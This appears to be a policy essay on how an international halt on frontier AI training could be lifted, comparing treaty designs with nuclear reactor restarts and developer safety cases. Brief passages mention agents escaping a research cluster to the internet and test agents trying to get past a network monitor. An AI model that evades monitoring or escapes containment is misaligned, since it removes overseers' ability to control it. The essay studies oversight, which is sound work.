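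Suppose the Director-General concludes that companies could safely train with ten times as much computing power, and proposes raising the ceiling to 10^25. Active decisions by the Council require consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. If Washington agrees and Beijing refuses, the ceiling stays at 10^24, whether Beijing doubts the safety evidence or wants Washington to relax its controls on chip exports first.

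The draft is less clear about what happens if neither government responds to a proposal to raise the ceiling. One provision lets the technical body modify the thresholds, while another has it propose changes that Council members may veto. The change would take effect under one reading but not under the other, and a real treaty would have to resolve this.

The Director-General can change a threshold immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. He would normally use this power to tighten the halt. If a discovery greatly reduced the compute needed for training, he might lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 on March 1. If the United States approved and China did not, the old ceiling would return on March 31.

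Either government can therefore block a tighter halt as well as a looser one, and a fixed ceiling loosens over time even if nobody changes it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^24 in a little over two years, and a company could then train it legally. The agreement would restrict AI research to slow this trend. If the restrictions worked badly and the Council deadlocked, the halt would weaken even though neither government had voted to relax it.

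The two governments could also relax the halt through exemptions. The technical body may allow runs above the ceiling for purposes that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both countries must be present at the facility and approve each run in writing.

The agreement has no planned end date. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave open what would show that, but suggest possible evidence, including an alignment research field with years of success, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a global AI project under international monitoring. The Council could adopt conditions like these in advance, but both members would still have to agree that the conditions had been met.

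### Inspectors and institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely more on expert agencies than on a council of governments. Companies developing models above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of those models and of their information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

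Some members of such a network already exist. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on the list, although Chinese research organisations presented a counterpart in February 2025. The treaty summary gives no voting rule, and the network would need one if the British institute found a model safe and the Japanese one did not. Governments would also have to decide whether their institutes could vote against them. The American member would presumably be CAISI, whose staff work for a cabinet secretary.

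The limits of testing are a bigger difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a model may show none because it was given the wrong test. A network of institutes could therefore justify starting a pause much more easily than ending one, unless its members agreed on some other kind of evidence.

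The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* defines a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligence. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, so the halt would continue for any developer without its approval. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, ten times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

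The IAEA's board has 35 members, decides most questions by simple majority and gives no country a veto. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same voting rule could lift a halt over China's objection, or keep one in place over America's. But the IAEA inspects and reports; it does not license reactors or order them to close. The Security Council, where five countries have vetoes, decides whether to act on its reports. Governments accept majority voting at the IAEA partly because they have less to lose from a vote there than they would from one on frontier AI.

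### Five years, then a vote

Finke imagines a time-limited agreement signed by the NATO countries and China, 33 parties in all. During the first five years, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap on training, and would then decide whether to accept them. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Once the parties had accepted them, the organisation would determine when the conditions were met, and the cap would rise in steps.

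If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement for two more or to terminate it. Finke doesn't say what happens if they can't agree on either, but he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so it would presumably expire. A country that wanted to resume could then end the halt by rejecting every set of conditions and every extension. The council of two also requires unanimity, but its halt continues by default, so a single refusal keeps it in place.

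Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset of signatories could be enough if unanimity looks unlikely. This would stop one small country from ending the halt by refusing to cooperate. It would also make a place in the subset what countries want most from the negotiations. Finke would allow a country to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

His deadline gives governments a reason to finish the work, but he acknowledges drawbacks. Developers who expect the agreement to expire can spend the last year buying chips and preparing training runs, and interested parties know when to lobby. He found little precedent for anything better. The treaties he reviewed, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, mostly cover how a country can leave early. None sets conditions for ending the treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

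### The hardwired pause

The Berkeley professors behind the hardwired pause, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, published a working paper on it in early October 2026 as part of a group of more than two dozen researchers. Under their plan, factories could still make inference-only chips, which are for running finished models, for example to answer a user's question.

Somebody would have to approve the models that run on these chips. In Mint, the professors don't say who would do this or who would end the pause. Holliday told Nautilus that the chips could be set up to run only models that "have passed some safety standards". He also said that the group had studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is doing so. Those two governments, or a body they created, would therefore probably approve the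 models.

The approver would have less room for error than in the other designs. Some inference-only chips would have a particular model's weights built into the hardware, so the owners could not retrain the model on those chips if testers later found a dangerous flaw. The professors add that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. Those developers would then profit from keeping the pause in place.

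Restarting would also involve countries outside the council. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. By refusing export licences, the Dutch and German governments could slow a restart that the United States and China had approved. They have less influence over China, because according to PauseAI, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already make AI chips with older machines in 2024, though many were defective.

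Inference-only chips, which can run AI models but not train them, aren't ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates manufacturing them as moderately feasible within one to four years, and warns that owners could probably adapt some current inference chips for training. Until better chips exist, the pause would depend on monitoring the training chips already in data centres, and states could lift it as quickly as any other halt.

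| Design | Who proposes lifting | Who votes | Majority needed | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of two (Scher and colleagues) | The technical body, through its Director-General | The United States and China | Both | The halt continues |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Presumably the institutes, after audits | The network of institutes | None given in the treaty's summary | Depends on whether a pause stands until the network withdraws it |
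| Agency like the IAEA (PauseAI) | The developer that seeks approval | The agency | Simple majority, if it copied the IAEA's board | No approval, so no training |
| Five-year agreement (Finke) | A new organisation proposes conditions | The parties | All, or a chosen subset | It apparently expires, unless the parties extend it by two years |
| Hardwired pause (Mint) | Nobody named | Probably the United States and China | Not specified | Factories keep making inference-only chips, so the pause continues |

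### Two governments deciding for everyone

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. Everyone else would have no vote on the two-member Council but would live with the consequences if it wrongly lifted or kept the halt. Other parties could join the Council's debates if the two members invited them. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement easier to adapt because fewer parties have to consent, and they expect other powerful states to negotiate their way in.

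A small council can adapt quickly, which is a good reason to let it set thresholds when new research calls for a quick change. That is a weaker reason to let it end the halt, since a few months of consultation would add little to the halt's length. A treaty could let the two leading powers tighten restrictions by themselves in urgent cases but require wider consent to lift the halt.

Two rivals on the Council might also cooperate at other countries' expense. They could approve exemptions for each other's laboratories while the Council kept every other country below the ceiling. Each would have a veto but little reason to use it, since the arrangement would keep both of them ahead. A government that objected could not easily leave in protest, because the draft would also bar countries outside the agreement from getting AI chips that could lead to superintelligence.

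Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, but its membership would be difficult because Beijing would not accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one Taiwan has with the IAEA, which inspects its nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under such an arrangement, Taiwan would carry out much of any restart in chip production without having voted on it.

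### Whether anyone would obey

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason to expect an AI treaty to fail. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and four more have acquired them since. The article argues that American military protection did more than the treaty to keep allies such as Japan from building their own.

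The count is a little unfair because, as Finke notes, Israel probably had nuclear weapons before the treaty existed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, so holding the number to nine is a considerable achievement, whether or not the treaty deserves the credit. But Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and by that standard a treaty with three or four violations has failed.

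Cheating on a halt would be hard to hide at first. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. Rivals have also accepted inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites.

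Violations of a halt get harder to detect as training needs fewer chips. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 after five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every pause policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer catch violators. An international body would need to estimate when the halt would reach that point, because after that, countries that complied would be holding back while violators went ahead.

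Growth in computing power adds to the problem. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. Inspectors who had a year to catch a violator in 2035 might have only months by 2039, even if both governments had obeyed every rule until then.

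The same stock of chips makes the end of a halt dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's own warning that computing power left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. This is a reason to raise a cap in steps, as Finke proposes, rather than let a treaty expire. The hardwired pause would reduce the danger by stopping production of new training chips, although existing ones would still need to wear out or go out of service.

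Lifting a halt by mistake would be hard to undo, partly because governments could then have more to police. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a ban on training is enough only while no catastrophically dangerous model exists. Once one did, governments would also have to monitor who was running it, including on small clusters of chips. They might therefore need a much more intrusive treaty to correct the mistake, just when the country that had the model would be least willing to sign one.

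### Where the US–China dialogue stands

No existing institution could decide when a halt ends. The United States and China are the two governments that matter most, and the nearest thing they have to a forum is the dialogue they announced after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026. On September 25 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

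These announcements concerned talks and warnings, and neither government promised to limit training. Nautilus reported after early October that both had refused to slow AI through regulation. An incident channel could still be the first step toward a broader agreement, because two governments that had never shared a report of an AI accident could hardly agree on when training was safe. The plan from Scher and colleagues also starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds restrictions later.

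Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Trump has shown no interest in pausing first. If a later president paused first, that president alone would decide when the negotiations had failed, and American companies would resume on that judgement.

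## How nuclear reactors were allowed to restart

No public body has yet had to decide whether frontier AI training may resume. Nuclear regulators have made a comparable decision many times, and two of their longest halts are well documented. In Pennsylvania, an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stood idle for more than six years after the one beside it partly melted in 1979. In Japan, most of the reactors that stopped after the 2011 Fukushima accident have still not restarted. The two countries differed in who could refuse a restart and in what caused the delays.

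### The order at Three Mile Island

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was already shut down for refuelling when Unit 2 had its accident on March 28, 1979. On July 2 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American reactors, ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep Unit 1 shut until further notice. The Commission explained why in its *Order and Notice of Hearing*, issued on August 9. Some reasons applied to every reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox, because that design placed a heavy burden on operators when the water supply to the steam generators faltered. Others applied only to Unit 1. The Commission doubted that Metropolitan Edison's managers were competent, that the reactor could run safely beside the clean-up of Unit 2, and that the emergency plans were good enough.

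The design alone would not have kept Unit 1 shut down for long. In 1979 the Commission let Rancho Seco, a California reactor also designed by Babcock & Wilcox, resume operation before holding a hearing.

Metropolitan Edison had to complete eight sets of short-term actions before it could restart Unit 1. It had to make the emergency water supply more reliable, retrain and re-examine every operator, hold an emergency exercise and separate the unit's waste systems from those of its damaged neighbour. It also had to show reasonable progress on longer-term work. An inspector could check most of this, but the company had to demonstrate its "managerial capability and resources" as well, and the Commission did not say what result would be good enough.

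The Commission assigned a licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists to hold hearings near the plant and recommend whether Unit 1 should restart. Under a tentative schedule, the board would finish in 335 days. The Commission's staff would certify that the company had carried out the required actions, and the commissioners would decide within 35 days of that certification. The reactor would stay shut unless they voted to lift the order, but they had to lift it once public health, safety or interest no longer required the shutdown.

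### What took six years

The board took more than two years to issue its first decision, in August 1981, which found the company's management good enough for a restart. In December it reached the same conclusion about the equipment and emergency plans. Shortly before the first decision, however, the staff had told the board that two senior operators might have cheated on federal licensing examinations. The board reopened the hearings and appointed a special master to take evidence. In July 1982 it decided that the integrity of the company's training and testing had failed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating*. It still favoured a restart, with four new conditions on training.

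Harold Hartman, who had operated Unit 2, said that workers there had falsified leak tests before the accident. The Justice Department prosecuted Metropolitan Edison and asked the Commission not to look into the leak tests until the case was over. In February 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six more, and was convicted. Meanwhile its parent had sued Babcock & Wilcox over the accident, and the Commission had its staff search the trial records for anything relevant to the restart.

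In *TMI-1 Restart* (1984), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff reviewed nine investigations and concluded that if they had known about the conduct of the reactor's former operator during the original hearings, they would probably have found that it did not meet the safety standard. But they accepted GPU Nuclear, a sister company that had taken over the reactor in 1982, because it had better people and procedures. GPU Nuclear had replaced its president, added three outside directors with their own staff to monitor its reactors, and promised that nobody licensed to operate Unit 2 would operate Unit 1, except the manager of operations, whom investigators had cleared.

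The hearings lasted more than 155 days and involved 13 parties, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985). The Commission took until 1984 to settle the last questions about equipment, while questions about honesty and competence kept coming back. The vote to lift the shutdown order came 71 months after the order was issued and 45 months after the board first approved the company's management.

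The regulator was responsible for only part of that delay. In 1981 a corrosive chemical got into Unit 1's cooling water and badly damaged its steam generators. Commissioner James Asselstine wrote in May 1985 that the repairs had "only recently been completed". Even if the Commission had approved a restart in early 1982, the reactor could not have run, so the inquiry into the company delayed the restart by less than the full six years.

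### The vote

In February 1985 the commissioners overruled their own appeal board, which had wanted new hearings on the leak tests. They said that those involved no longer worked at Unit 1 and that the company had changed its procedures. The only questions left open were the training programme, which the licensing board approved in early May, and whether Herman Dieckamp, the parent company's president, had told the truth in a 1979 message about the accident to a congressman.

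On May 29 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 4 to 1 to lift the shutdown order, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Approves TMI-1 Restart* (1985) reported. The licensing board had not yet ruled on Dieckamp's message. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the parties, argued that the Commission's 1979 statement still bound it to complete all hearings, decisions and reviews before lifting the order. The Commission answered that the law required it to lift the order once the concerns behind the order were resolved, and that Dieckamp's message had no bearing on whether the reactor was safe.

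This was a reasonable answer, but it also shows how exit conditions can change during a long halt. All five commissioners who set the conditions in 1979 had left by 1985, and their successors had to decide how much of the original promise still mattered.

Inspectors can audit only a small part of what happens at a plant, so they depend on the operator to tell them the truth. Asselstine, who cast the only vote against, thought the Commission had examined each offence separately and accepted the transfer of a few employees as the remedy, without asking why the offences kept happening.

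Commissioner Frederick Bernthal was also unhappy with the process, but he pointed out a weakness in the critics' case. The same company had been running another reactor, at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and no commissioner had seriously tried to shut it down. If the company's managers were unfit to run Unit 1, they were presumably unfit to run Oyster Creek. Bernthal wanted more hearings for the sake of public confidence, but he voted for the restart because he thought Unit 1 met or exceeded the standards that applied to 93 other American plants.

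A regulator reviewing OpenAI's October restart would have faced the same two kinds of question. It could have tested whether the company's barriers kept agents off the internet. It would also have had to judge whether OpenAI would report a failure promptly, and the record from Pennsylvania suggests that the second question could take much longer to settle.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that economics played no role in its decision. In a footnote to the same order, it refused a request to delay the restart, partly because each month of delay would cost customers $6.7 million. The two statements are compatible because the legal test for a delay includes harm to others. But the cost of delay affected when the reactor could run, though not whether it could.

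### A slow return to full power

The commissioners required the company to raise Unit 1's power in steps, with pauses, and it could not start until the staff approved its schedule. The staff also had to watch the reactor more closely than usual and report publicly after six and twelve months. A week after the vote, Dircks (1985) told the commissioners in *Augmented Inspection Program for TMI-1 Restart* that the staff had approved the schedule. The company expected to need at least 99 days to reach sustained full power.

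The staff had once proposed holding the reactor at 25 percent of full power until they were satisfied with the new management. Asselstine wanted to keep it there for at least six months and require a vote of the commissioners before it went higher. The majority refused to impose such a limit because it considered the doubts about management resolved. It scheduled a gradual increase in power as a precaution against equipment failing after six idle years. Asselstine's proposal would also have given the Commission a second chance to say no after it had seen the new managers run the reactor.

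Opponents went to court within minutes of the vote, and a federal appeals court kept the reactor shut over the summer. The Supreme Court allowed the restart on October 2 (Governor of Pennsylvania, *Statement*, 1985), and operators started Unit 1 the next day. It ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. The lack of a serious accident in those years is reassuring but doesn't prove that the 1985 decision was right, since even a badly managed reactor would probably have avoided one for that long.

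### What the neighbours could do

On May 18, 1982, the three counties around the plant held a nonbinding referendum on the restart, and a majority in each voted against it. In 1979, Governor Dick Thornburgh had declared his "strong opposition" to any restart before several serious issues were resolved, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, a record kept by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group opposed to the restart. In 1985, he and both of the state's senators asked the commissioners to postpone their decision, the Christian Science Monitor reported, but the commissioners went ahead.

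In its 1985 order, the Commission told the voters that their referendum was a valuable sign of public concern. It added that it was not a legislature and that Congress had told it to decide on its own expert judgement of safety. The Commission did not have to consider the residents' distress either, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that environmental law did not require it.

Residents could influence the decision by taking part in the proceeding, though not through their vote. Local groups and a couple named Marjorie and Norman Aamodt were parties to it, so they could submit evidence, comment on the staff's reports and appeal. A week before the final vote, Three Mile Island Alert tried to reopen the record by citing another instance of cheating, although the company had disclosed it a year earlier.

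Under this arrangement, elected representatives controlled the standard and an expert body decided how it applied to each case. This is a defensible way to run a regulator, but people who would never accept a restart had to make the same technical arguments as people who accepted the standard, because the Commission could not act on any other kind.

### Japan writes the standards first

Japan's reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, though no single order covered them all. Utilities have to stop each reactor for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the accident they did not get the political agreement they needed to restart them. In May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan also asked one utility to close its Hamaoka plant, and the company complied although he had no legal power to order this. By May 2012 no reactor was running, for the first time in 42 years, according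 to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), a chronology from Nippon.com.

The first restart was a political decision. Ministers drew up provisional safety standards within days in April 2012, and the cabinet approved the restart of two reactors at Ōi that June. The first was running again in July. The government feared summer power cuts and had not yet set up the independent regulator it had promised.

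Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority began work in September 2012. Its predecessor had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry had found that regulators and utilities colluded before the Fukushima accident. The prime minister appoints the Authority's five commissioners with parliament's consent, and ministers cannot direct its safety decisions.

In July 2013 the Authority introduced new standards on earthquakes, tsunamis, severe accidents and terrorist attacks. The standards also applied to reactors that already had licences. The Authority wrote them in about ten months, before it accepted any applications, so no utility could negotiate the rules as part of its own case. By contrast, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 while its largest run was on hold.

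### The steps of a restart review

A Japanese utility needs several approvals from the Authority before it can restart a reactor:

1. The Authority checks the basic design against the 2013 standards and invites public comment on its draft conclusions.
2. It reviews a construction plan, which covers the detailed design of the buildings and equipment.
3. It approves the operating rules, including training and emergency procedures.
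4. Its inspectors check the finished work before and during the start.

Officials and newspapers often say a reactor has "passed" after the basic design review, which can make a restart sound closer than it is. The Authority found in 2025 that Tomari's third reactor met the standards but was still reviewing its construction plan in late 2026, according to UA.News' *Japan holds Tomari nuclear plant accident drills*, a summary of a *Japan Times* report.

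Kyushu Electric applied to restart its Sendai plant, in southern Japan, on the day the standards took effect. The Authority approved the basic design in September 2014 and the last of the documents in May 2015. The first Sendai reactor restarted that August, 25 months after the application.

The Authority could still stop a reactor after approving it. Utilities have five years after approval of the construction plan to build a separate facility from which staff could control a reactor after a terrorist attack. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline and had to shut the first Sendai reactor from March to November 2020. The same rule is holding up the seventh reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had hoped to start the reactor in August 2029, but the discovery of weak concrete may delay the start by more than a year, according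 to UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world's largest nuclear plant*.

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. By late 2026, utilities had restarted 15 of the remaining 33, and seven more were going through the approval process. Utilities have decided to scrap the other 21, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi. For many of the older ones, the upgrades needed to restart would have cost more than the remaining years of operation were worth. If the conditions for ending a halt are expensive to meet, the halt can become permanent even if nobody refuses an application.

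### The refusal at Tsuruga

The Authority rejected a restart application outright for the first time in November 2024, nine years after Japan Atomic Power had applied to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga. The standards forbid important reactor buildings directly above a fault that could move. The Authority concluded that the company had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor. A dispute over geological records that the company had rewritten took up part of the nine years.

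The company lost because it had to show that the fault was inactive and the evidence left this uncertain, though nobody proved that the fault was active. If the Authority had needed to prove the danger, the reactor might have restarted on the same geological evidence.

An AI regulator could write a similar rule, but it would have to choose a risk that a company could rule out. Geologists can often date the last movement of a fault from the layers of rock and soil above it, and the standards specify how far back they must look. An AI company might be able to rule out an unmonitored route from its research cluster to the internet, but it could never rule out any possibility of losing control of a future model.

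### Judging the company again

TEPCO had run Fukushima Daiichi, so the Authority had to decide whether the company was fit to operate Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In 2017 it decided that TEPCO was fit, provided the company added a set of safety promises to the plant's operating rules. That December it approved the basic design of the sixth and seventh reactors.

Security at the plant was poor. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room, and inspectors later found that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken for long periods. In April 2021 the Authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so no reactor there could start. It lifted the ban in December 2023.

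A favourable judgement about a company's character can therefore go out of date within a few years. The Authority could correct its judgement because it had inspectors at the plant and could stop work there. A body that dissolved after approving the restart could not have done so.

### Consent as a custom

Japanese utilities sign safety agreements with the prefecture and the host town, and by custom they do not restart a reactor until the governor and the mayor consent, though no statute gives either official a veto. The governor usually seeks the prefectural assembly's support before consenting.

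After the basic design approval, this took about two months at Sendai and almost eight years at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In 2016 the prefecture around Kashiwazaki-Kariwa elected a governor who opposed the restart. His successor, Hideyo Hanazumi, spent years on further reviews and said that he would consult the public before deciding. In early 2025 campaigners presented more than 140,000 signatures for a referendum, but the assembly rejected it. In a survey the prefecture published that October, about 60 percent of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met. Hanazumi approved the restart in November anyway, and the assembly backed him in December.

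TEPCO started the sixth reactor in January 2026, for the first time in almost 14 years. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* that by June it was helping Japan meet heavy electricity demand during a global oil crisis. She also found that the plant's storage pools for used fuel would be full in five years and that Japan had no viable plan for permanent disposal. The long review had not required such a plan before the restart.

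Utilities follow the custom because they need their neighbours' cooperation for decades. The default also matters, because a governor's disapproval could keep an idle reactor shut down but not stop a running one. In 2016 a new governor of Kagoshima, where the Sendai plant is, twice asked Kyushu Electric to stop its reactors for checks. The company refused and kept them running, since he had no legal power to stop it.

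Consent also fills a gap in the Authority's review, which does not judge whether residents could escape an accident, because local governments write the evacuation plans. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the emergency plan was one of the restart conditions. In Japan, the governor is often the only person with the power to refuse a restart who also has to consider evacuation. The national government, Hokkaido and local towns held a drill for an accident at Tomari in late 2026, with about 8,500 residents expected to take part, according to UA.News.

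But the custom does not always consult the people most at risk. Host towns receive taxes and jobs from a plant, while towns slightly farther away must prepare evacuation plans and usually have no say. At the Tokai plant, north-east of Tokyo, the operator agreed in 2018 to seek consent from five neighbouring municipalities as well as the host village. This is fairer, but it adds five more ways to block a restart, and the reactor was still idle in late 2026.

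### Who could refuse, and for how long

| Step | Three Mile Island 1 | Sendai 1 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the equipment or basic design | 28 months, by the licensing board | 14 months, by the Authority | 51 months, by the Authority |
| Doubts about the operator | 45 months from the first favourable finding to the vote | No separate delay | 32-month ban on moving fuel |
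| Local consent | Not required; voters, governor and senators opposed or urged delay | 2 months after the design approval | Almost 8 years after the design approval |
| Courts | 4-month delay | No delay | No delay |
| Total | 75 months from the shutdown order | 25 months from the application | 148 months from the application |

The steps overlap, so they do not add up to the totals. For example, TEPCO could not have used the governor's consent while the Authority still banned it from moving fuel.

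The Sendai and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plants had the same regulator and standards, and their utilities applied to restart them within three months of each other. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's review took much longer, mainly because the plant's operator, TEPCO, had caused the Fukushima accident. A rule that sets the same conditions for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably also produce halts of different lengths.

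No reactor that restarted under these procedures has had a serious accident since, but such accidents are so rare that this is little evidence that the reviews were strict enough. There is better evidence that long halts do harm. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studied what happened when Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. That comparison depends on how many deaths one attributes to the accident and the evacuation, but the study is a rare attempt to measure the harm done by a halt. The people harmed by higher electricity prices had no role in the restart reviews.

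### Where the comparison with AI fails

Reactor regulators had a standard to apply. "Reasonable assurance" of safety is no more precise than the "justified confidence" that Barnett and Scher want before an AI moratorium ends, but the Commission had detailed regulations for applying it, and Bernthal could compare Unit 1 with 93 other plants. No regulator has a set of frontier training runs that everyone agrees were safe. Japan's Authority wrote its standards in ten months because engineers already understood how reactors fail and had learned from Fukushima what they had neglected.

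By 1979 utilities had also been running commercial reactors for two decades, and Unit 1 had run for more than four years, so its operators already knew its normal behaviour before the restart. A frontier training run produces a system that nobody has used, so approving one is closer to licensing a new type of reactor. AI reviews may therefore need more time than those in the table, even though those were slow.

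Raising a reactor's power in steps works because problems at low power usually do less damage, and operators can shut the reactor down. OpenAI's small training runs in August served a similar purpose. But a small model may not show the dangerous abilities of a larger one trained in the same way, and shutting down a data centre does not recover a model that has been copied elsewhere.

An idle reactor also doesn't give rivals a lead. While Unit 1 was shut, Metropolitan Edison's customers paid more for electricity from other plants, but no foreign utility used those six years to build something that would put the United States at a disadvantage. A unilateral six-year American halt on AI training would be several times longer than the country's estimated lead over China, so the regulator would be under pressure that the Commission never faced. Japan's government was under pressure from fuel prices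 and electricity demand, but that pressure is milder because a country can buy fuel abroad.

The nuclear cases therefore show how long a regulator can wait when delay costs only money. They are less useful for predicting how long an AI regulator would keep a halt in place.

Local consent is also hard to apply to AI. A reactor accident does most of its harm nearby, so it makes some sense to ask the governor and the host town for consent. But people living near a data centre in Texas would be in no more danger from an escaped model than people in Lagos or Seoul, so the nearest equivalent to local consent would be the consent of every country.

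It is also easy to tell whether a reactor is running. At Three Mile Island, anybody across the river could see whether steam was rising from Unit 1's cooling towers. A training run gives no such sign, so a data centre's neighbours would have to rely on an inspector or the company to tell them that the halt was still in force.

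## Whose evidence the decision rests on

A regulator, legislature, scientific panel or treaty council would need someone else to tell it what was happening inside a data centre. The developer has the model, the computers that run it, the records of how it behaved and most of the people who understand those records. Unless the deciding body has another source, it will judge the developer's application on evidence the developer supplied.

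Relying on the developer's evidence is a problem even if everyone is honest, because the developer decides which tests to run, when it has tested enough and which results to report. If its engineers haven't thought of the failure that matters, the evidence won't point to it, and a reader will struggle to notice the gap.

### What goes into a safety case

Engineers call this kind of file a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. Britain has required one from offshore oil platform operators since the 1990s, after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the platform can't operate until the regulator accepts it.

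The claim in a safety case states what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence consists of designs, test results and operating records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. A developer that wanted to resume training after an escape might write something like this:

| Part | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agents in this research cluster cannot reach the internet without setting off an alarm that stops them | Anyone can ask whether it is the right claim. This one leaves out what a person might do with the finished model |
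| Argument | All traffic leaves through one gateway, a monitor reads all of it, and test agents failed to get past the monitor | A specialist who has the full text can look for gaps, such as a route that avoids the gateway |
| Evidence | Network plans, logs of the test attacks, alarm records | Only someone with access to the systems can tell whether the records are accurate, and it takes very wide access to tell whether any are missing |

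A careful reader can find weaknesses in a developer's safety case from the argument alone. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this, although METR had also seen some unpublished material. METR had not found the model dangerous, but if a halt continues by default, an inadequate case is enough to refuse a restart.

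Checking the evidence is harder. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and an outsider reading its previous assessments would have had no reason to notice it.

A safety case can also look complete and be nearly worthless. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the company hired as independent adviser had supported approving the safety case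 without properly checking the work.

### Degrees of access

How much an outsider can verify depends on how far the developer lets her in. The table starts with the least access.

| Access | What the outsider can learn | What she still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The developer's conclusions and some of its figures | Nearly everything behind them |
| Testing the finished model | What the model can do, and how it behaves in her tests | How the developer trained it, and what stronger models it has |
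| The private file | Whether the public account matches the private one | Whether the private account matches the facts |
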